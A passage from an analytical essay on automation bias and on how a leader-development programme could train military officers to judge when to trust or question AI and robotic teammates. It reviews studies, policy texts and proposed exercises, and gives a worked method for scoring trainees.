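But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The number of colonoscopies at the centres, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors may find fewer growths. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

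Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI after its introduction, compared with 28.4% of examinations before they had any AI. The gap could be chance, but it would also be expected if heavier workloads or healthier patients had lowered detection both with and without AI. The doctors could instead have lost more skill than the AI made up for, though that would be surprising after three months.

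If the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may still have known how to recognise a growth but searched less actively without the boxes they were used to seeing around suspicious spots. That would be closer to complacency than to lost skill, and complacency can affect people who know a system well. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after testing its Autopilot in 2016 that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls".

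A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout and the others to work with it, then switch the AI off and keep measuring detection rates. If detection recovered within a few weeks, the doctors had probably just got out of the habit of searching. A slower recovery would suggest that they had lost some of the skill they need to catch the AI's mistakes.

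## What a leader-development programme could include

Most of the doctors, pilots and students in these experiments had to accept or reject one piece of advice at a time. The leader of a team with a robot instead decides how long people have to check the robot's reports, who may override it, and how to treat a subordinate who questions it. These decisions can undo good training. For example, an operator who has learned to verify every alarm can't do so if the commander wants an answer in ten seconds.

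### What leaders decide

*What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) cites research showing that people defer to machines more when a situation is demanding, rushed and stressful. Critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that military AI may pick targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

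Before agreeing to a pace, a commander can work out how much time it leaves for each decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026) mentions a 2025 goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Kahn and colleagues describe a US Army corps that used the Maven system to match, with 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The two figures come from separate accounts, so this is only an illustration.

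Leaders also decide what a machine may do without supervision. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command's governance board decides which tasks AI agents may perform without a person's involvement. In October 2026 people were still supervising all of the agents' work. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Nobody could check that much work by redoing it, so someone has to decide which parts people will examine.

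Whether questioning is welcome depends partly on who gets the blame. Michael Hay, a research psychologist at Fort Leavenworth, points out in an article for the Modern War Institute that a commander who follows their own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can claim to have used the best tool available. The radiologists who felt legally obliged to follow up false alarms faced the same incentive. A leader can weaken that incentive by judging an override on the evidence available at the time, even if the machine turns out to have been right.

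Leaders and operators may also start with different attitudes to AI. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey of 18,000 adults in which younger generations trusted AI more than older ones. A sceptical colonel might assume that the lieutenants are just as sceptical and never ask how they check the robot.

### What already exists

According to West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, all first-year cadets from the Class of 2029 onwards take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. In CY305, another core course, cadets use generative AI in projects. The academy's description of this teaching covers ethics and critical thinking but mentions no exercise in which the AI gives cadets wrong advice. An AI Task Force is responsible for defining what cadets should know and be able to do by graduation.

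AI105 can't be the reason the cadets in Kahn's study followed so little wrong advice, because they took the survey in May 2025, before the Class of 2029 arrived.

Training for people already in service is at an earlier stage. In December 2026 a defence intelligence training board was still working on "very basic" requirements (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). A general quoted in *LANPAC 2026* (DVIDS, 2026) wanted data literacy in every intelligence soldier's training. The Army has also created a career path for officers who specialise in AI, with the first selections due from January 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*). These specialists could tell a commander how a system fails, but the commander would still have to decide how long to spend checking it.

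Other proposals come from military educators and officers. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) wants commanders to draw a "competence line" between tasks given to machines, tasks shared by people and machines, and tasks soldiers must be able to do alone, and then to train and test their soldiers accordingly. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the Army's Command and General Staff School, argue that any training with AI should include training against over-reliance.

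Hay's proposal applies to AI three parts of the leadership requirements model, the Army's official account of what a leader should be and do. Under "intellect", leaders prepare themselves to question the AI's recommendations and practise the thinking skills they need with or without it. Under "leads", they question the AI in front of subordinates, keep the team talking and take responsibility for the decision. Under "achieves", they prepare their units for times when the AI is wrong, slow, unavailable or manipulated by an enemy.

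Because the Army already uses this model, instructors could add AI to existing courses without a new framework. But leaders who agree with the model may not follow it. Mosier's pilots endorsed the right rule about fire warnings just after breaking it. Hay accepts that nobody yet knows how automation bias will affect Army units under combat stress. He wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, for example by comparing rested units with sleep-deprived ones.

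The main international commitment is the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Under clause G, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, make sound judgements about using it, and reduce the risk of automation bias. This includes commanders who approve the use of a system but never operate it. Under clause C, senior officials should oversee AI with high-consequence uses.

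Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. But it is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it sets no syllabus, minimum hours or test, so a state could claim to comply after giving its officers only a slide presentation. The clause also mentions automation bias but not the opposite error of trusting a system too little. A draft text on autonomous weapons from a UN expert group, dated May 2025, similarly calls for measures against automation bias. An instructor who took either text too literally might produce officers who reject good advice from machines.

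European civilian law places more emphasis on authority. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to purely military systems, but for high-risk civilian systems it requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that taught nurses to spot an AI's mistakes but did not let them overrule it would probably not comply. The Act also requires designers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system.

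### Exercises that researchers have tested

**Judging before seeing the advice.** Trainees write down their own answer, see the machine's, and then make a final decision. An instructor could adapt the aircraft survey by replacing its aircraft with images from the unit's own sensors. When a trainee sides with the machine and is wrong, the first answer shows whether the trainee gave up a right answer or had already made the same mistake.

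A programme could train leaders to make their own assessment before seeing the AI's. The evidence that this reduces over-reliance is mixed, and the results for doctors in the eardrum study show that it doesn't always work. It also takes time, and it helps little if the trainee can't do the task alone. A leader could apply this to a team by asking staff for their assessments before anyone opens the AI's report, though the evidence comes from studies of individuals.

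The programme could include one practice run in which the robot rolls past a tripwire without reporting it, and another in which it raises a false alarm over a harmless cable. The instructor would let the trainees discover each failure, then explain what they missed.

The Berlin experiments support this kind of training, but its benefits were narrow, so trainees need to encounter more than one kind of failure. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens compares the method to inoculation and adds that people learn more robustly from experience than from description.

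Much less evidence supports staging false alarms. The Berlin trainees encountered missed faults and wrong diagnoses, but no alarms about faults that did not exist. Too many false alarms could also teach trainees to ignore the robot. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* warns that trust can fall sharply after people see an AI make an error, although obvious errors can help them learn when to trust it.

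Instructors can't avoid this problem by using the robot's real error rate. If the robot errs once in 100 reports, a session of 50 reports has only a 39% chance of containing an error. Instructors therefore have to stage extra failures and then tell trainees how much rarer failures are in real use.

Trainees could practise using a robot's test record to decide which of its reports to check when they don't have time to check them all. Suppose the robot is right 96% of the time in daylight and 70% of the time in smoke, and sends ten reports from each. On average, 3.4 of the 20 reports will be wrong. If a team can check only ten, and a check always reveals an error, it would catch an average of 3.0 errors by checking all the reports from smoke, compared with 1.7 by choosing at random.

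This exercise fits the finding that people benefit more from descriptions of where a system fails than from general warnings. Cues attached to a system's individual reports can also help. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), 98 undergraduates identified ships through a simulated periscope with an aid that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the aid had a human-like face and whether its tone of voice carried useful information. The useful information helped people calibrate their trust, but superficial human likeness did not.

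But the signs can mislead, as the label "well tested" did in the West Point survey, so leaders need practice in questioning the test record. A robot that scored 96% on a dry training range may do much worse in a city in the rain.

**Coordination drills with the robotic teammate** let teams practise sending information before anyone asks for it and working around a teammate that fails. In the drone experiment by Johnson and colleagues, each failure had a practical solution. If the photographer's link to the pilot went down, the team could pass messages through the navigator. If the pilot reported a false position, someone had to alert an intelligence contact outside the team. Teams could rehearse these responses until they no longer had to work them out.

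Instructors could also measure progress with a ratio used by Johnson and colleagues, who divided the number of times people volunteered information by the number of times they requested it. Teams with coordination training had a higher ratio than either of the other groups. An instructor could calculate this ratio from a radio log.

However, the benefit was limited to the pilot's failures. *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, a related paper by Johnson, Demir and colleagues, concludes that the extent of the effect needs further study. Army Cyber Command now gives its AI agents the same work roles as people, so it could try such drills with real software instead of a researcher playing the AI.

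### Exercises that rest on expert opinion

Only expert opinion supports including the next three components. There is some evidence that the problems they address are real, but it does not show that these exercises solve them.

A programme could have a staff plan one operation without AI, then a similar one with it. Ringquist and Thompson recommend teaching staff procedures both ways, and Hay compares this to practising with a map and compass in case GPS fails. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026) that commanders develop intuition through practice and that deferring to AI erodes it.

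The Polish colonoscopy study is weak evidence that skills fade when people use AI, and we don't know how much unaided practice would preserve them. But unaided practice also shows the leader how well each person does the job alone, which helps in choosing someone to supervise the robot.

**Rules for verification and accountability.** Each trainee writes a one-page rule for an imaginary unit, stating which reports need a second source, how long a check may take, who can stop the machine and what the team must record. Other trainees then try to follow the rule during a rushed scenario. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* similarly argues for deciding in advance how authority is divided between pilot and automation, with rules for specific scenarios.

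An instruction to "verify" is unlikely to be enough, since it did not reliably help Skitka's students. A better rule would assign the check to a named person and set aside time for it. It could also specify how much to check. If an AI agent makes a mistake in one of every 50 documents, someone who reads 20 chosen at random has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one mistake. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 150, even if they recognise every mistake they see.

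Accountability can lead people to check the machine or to obey it, depending on what they expect to be blamed for. Rules can also fail when people forget them, as happened with the order to ready the Patriot launchers.

**Refresher sessions.** Every few months, and after each major software update, the unit takes a short test that includes both kinds of failure. Ringquist and Thompson report that US policy on autonomous weapons already requires regular training for operators. An article from Seton Hall University's Buccino Leadership Institute recommends repeated exposure to robots in low-risk training, along with planning for failure.

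The best interval between these sessions can only be guessed, because the Berlin experiments tested people after a week at most. An army could find out cheaply by retesting some units after one month, others after three and others after six.

Refresher training also needs to change when the robot's software does. Soldiers who learned that the old software failed in smoke may reject accurate reports from a new version that works in smoke. Repeated exposure will not necessarily build the right level of trust. The Buccino article recommends that leaders consistently say robots are part of the team, but the soldiers studied by Brewer and colleagues avoided autonomous functions even after substantial training, possibly for good reasons. A leader who tells soldiers to trust a robot before knowing how well it works may create the over-trust that the course is supposed to prevent.

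### How to score a trainee

A course needs a test that counts both errors. Suppose a trainee sees 40 recommendations, of which 30 are right and ten are wrong. As in the earlier worked example, each case has only two possible answers. These are invented results from before and after a course:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 30) | 29 | 24 |
| Right advice rejected | 1 | 6 |
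| Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 2 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 40) | 31 | 30 |

The trainee now follows half as much wrong advice but also rejects five more pieces of right advice, so the total number of correct decisions falls from 31 to 30. An instructor who measured only over-reliance would still call the course a success.

Did the trainee learn to tell good advice from bad, or just become harder to persuade? Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these two things, offers a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

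*d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted).

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means the trainee accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Before training, *d′* is 1.83 − 0.84, or 0.99. Afterwards it is 0.84 − (−0.25), or 1.09. The trainee is hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong, and has changed almost entirely by becoming more reluctant to accept any advice.

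The course should therefore keep its staged failures but stop adding more. It should then show trainees the correct advice they rejected and compare the machine's record with their own. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had worked with an aid tended to neglect it even when it performed better than they did. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this neglect.

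The instructor should also look at what the six rejected recommendations had in common. If most came from conditions in which the machine is very reliable, the trainee needs more practice with the test record. If the trainee's own first answers were wrong in those cases, more practice at the job itself may help. A trainee who still accepted only four wrong recommendations but went back to accepting 28 right ones would make 34 correct decisions.

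How much the lost point matters depends on the machine and the job. At these rates, the course would improve decisions if the machine were right less than about 71% of the time. If the machine were right 90% of the time, the course would lower the share of correct decisions from 89% to 78%. On the 40 test cases, the course prevents four errors of following wrong advice and adds five of rejecting right advice, so it would still be worthwhile if the first kind of error did more than 1.25 times as much harm as the second. The commander should make that judgement before the course begins.

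One trainee's results also depend heavily on luck. Even if the training had no effect, a change as large as the one from eight to four would happen about one time in six. Instructors should combine the results of a whole class before judging the course. They should also use different cases in the second test so that trainees can't answer from memory.

A trust questionnaire would not replace this test, because trust and actual dependence often correlate only weakly, as Wickens notes.

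A test for leaders should also cover their team. An instructor could give the leader a small staff and a deadline, and secretly tell one staff member that the robot is wrong. The leader passes if they hear the objection and act on it. This would identify leaders who score well alone but run teams in which nobody speaks up.

### Would better design and more staff do more?

A sceptic could argue that training is a poor substitute for better machines and enough people to watch them. The pilots' checklists and the AEGIS altitude display suggest that design matters. Wickens lists two design remedies alongside training. One is to automate less, for example by having the machine help with diagnosis but leaving the decision to a person. The other is to make the machine more transparent by showing how confident it is or giving easy access to its raw data. Transparency reduced the harm from automation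 failures in 12 of the 15 transparency studies he cites, and increased it in none.

Machines can also adjust their help to the user. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a system that improved team performance by giving people cues when it detected that they trusted it too much or too little.

Staffing may be an even more basic problem, and a course for captains would not solve it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

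Training can't make up for an unreadable display or a missing analyst, so the objection is right on that point. But Konaev and colleagues argue that technical improvements are necessary but not sufficient for well-calibrated trust. In the earlier experiments, for instance, explanations sometimes led people to accept more wrong advice. Automating less also means that people lose some of the machine's help when it is right. And a unit usually has to work with the equipment it receives until the next upgrade.

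Leaders also make many of the decisions that the sceptic cares about. A battalion commander can often add a second observer, slow the tempo or keep a robot off a task, even though they can't redesign the robot's display. A course could give each trainee a robot, a heavy workload and too few people to check everything, then ask which tasks the robot should not do. Trainees would then defend their answers to an instructor playing a superior who wants the work done faster.
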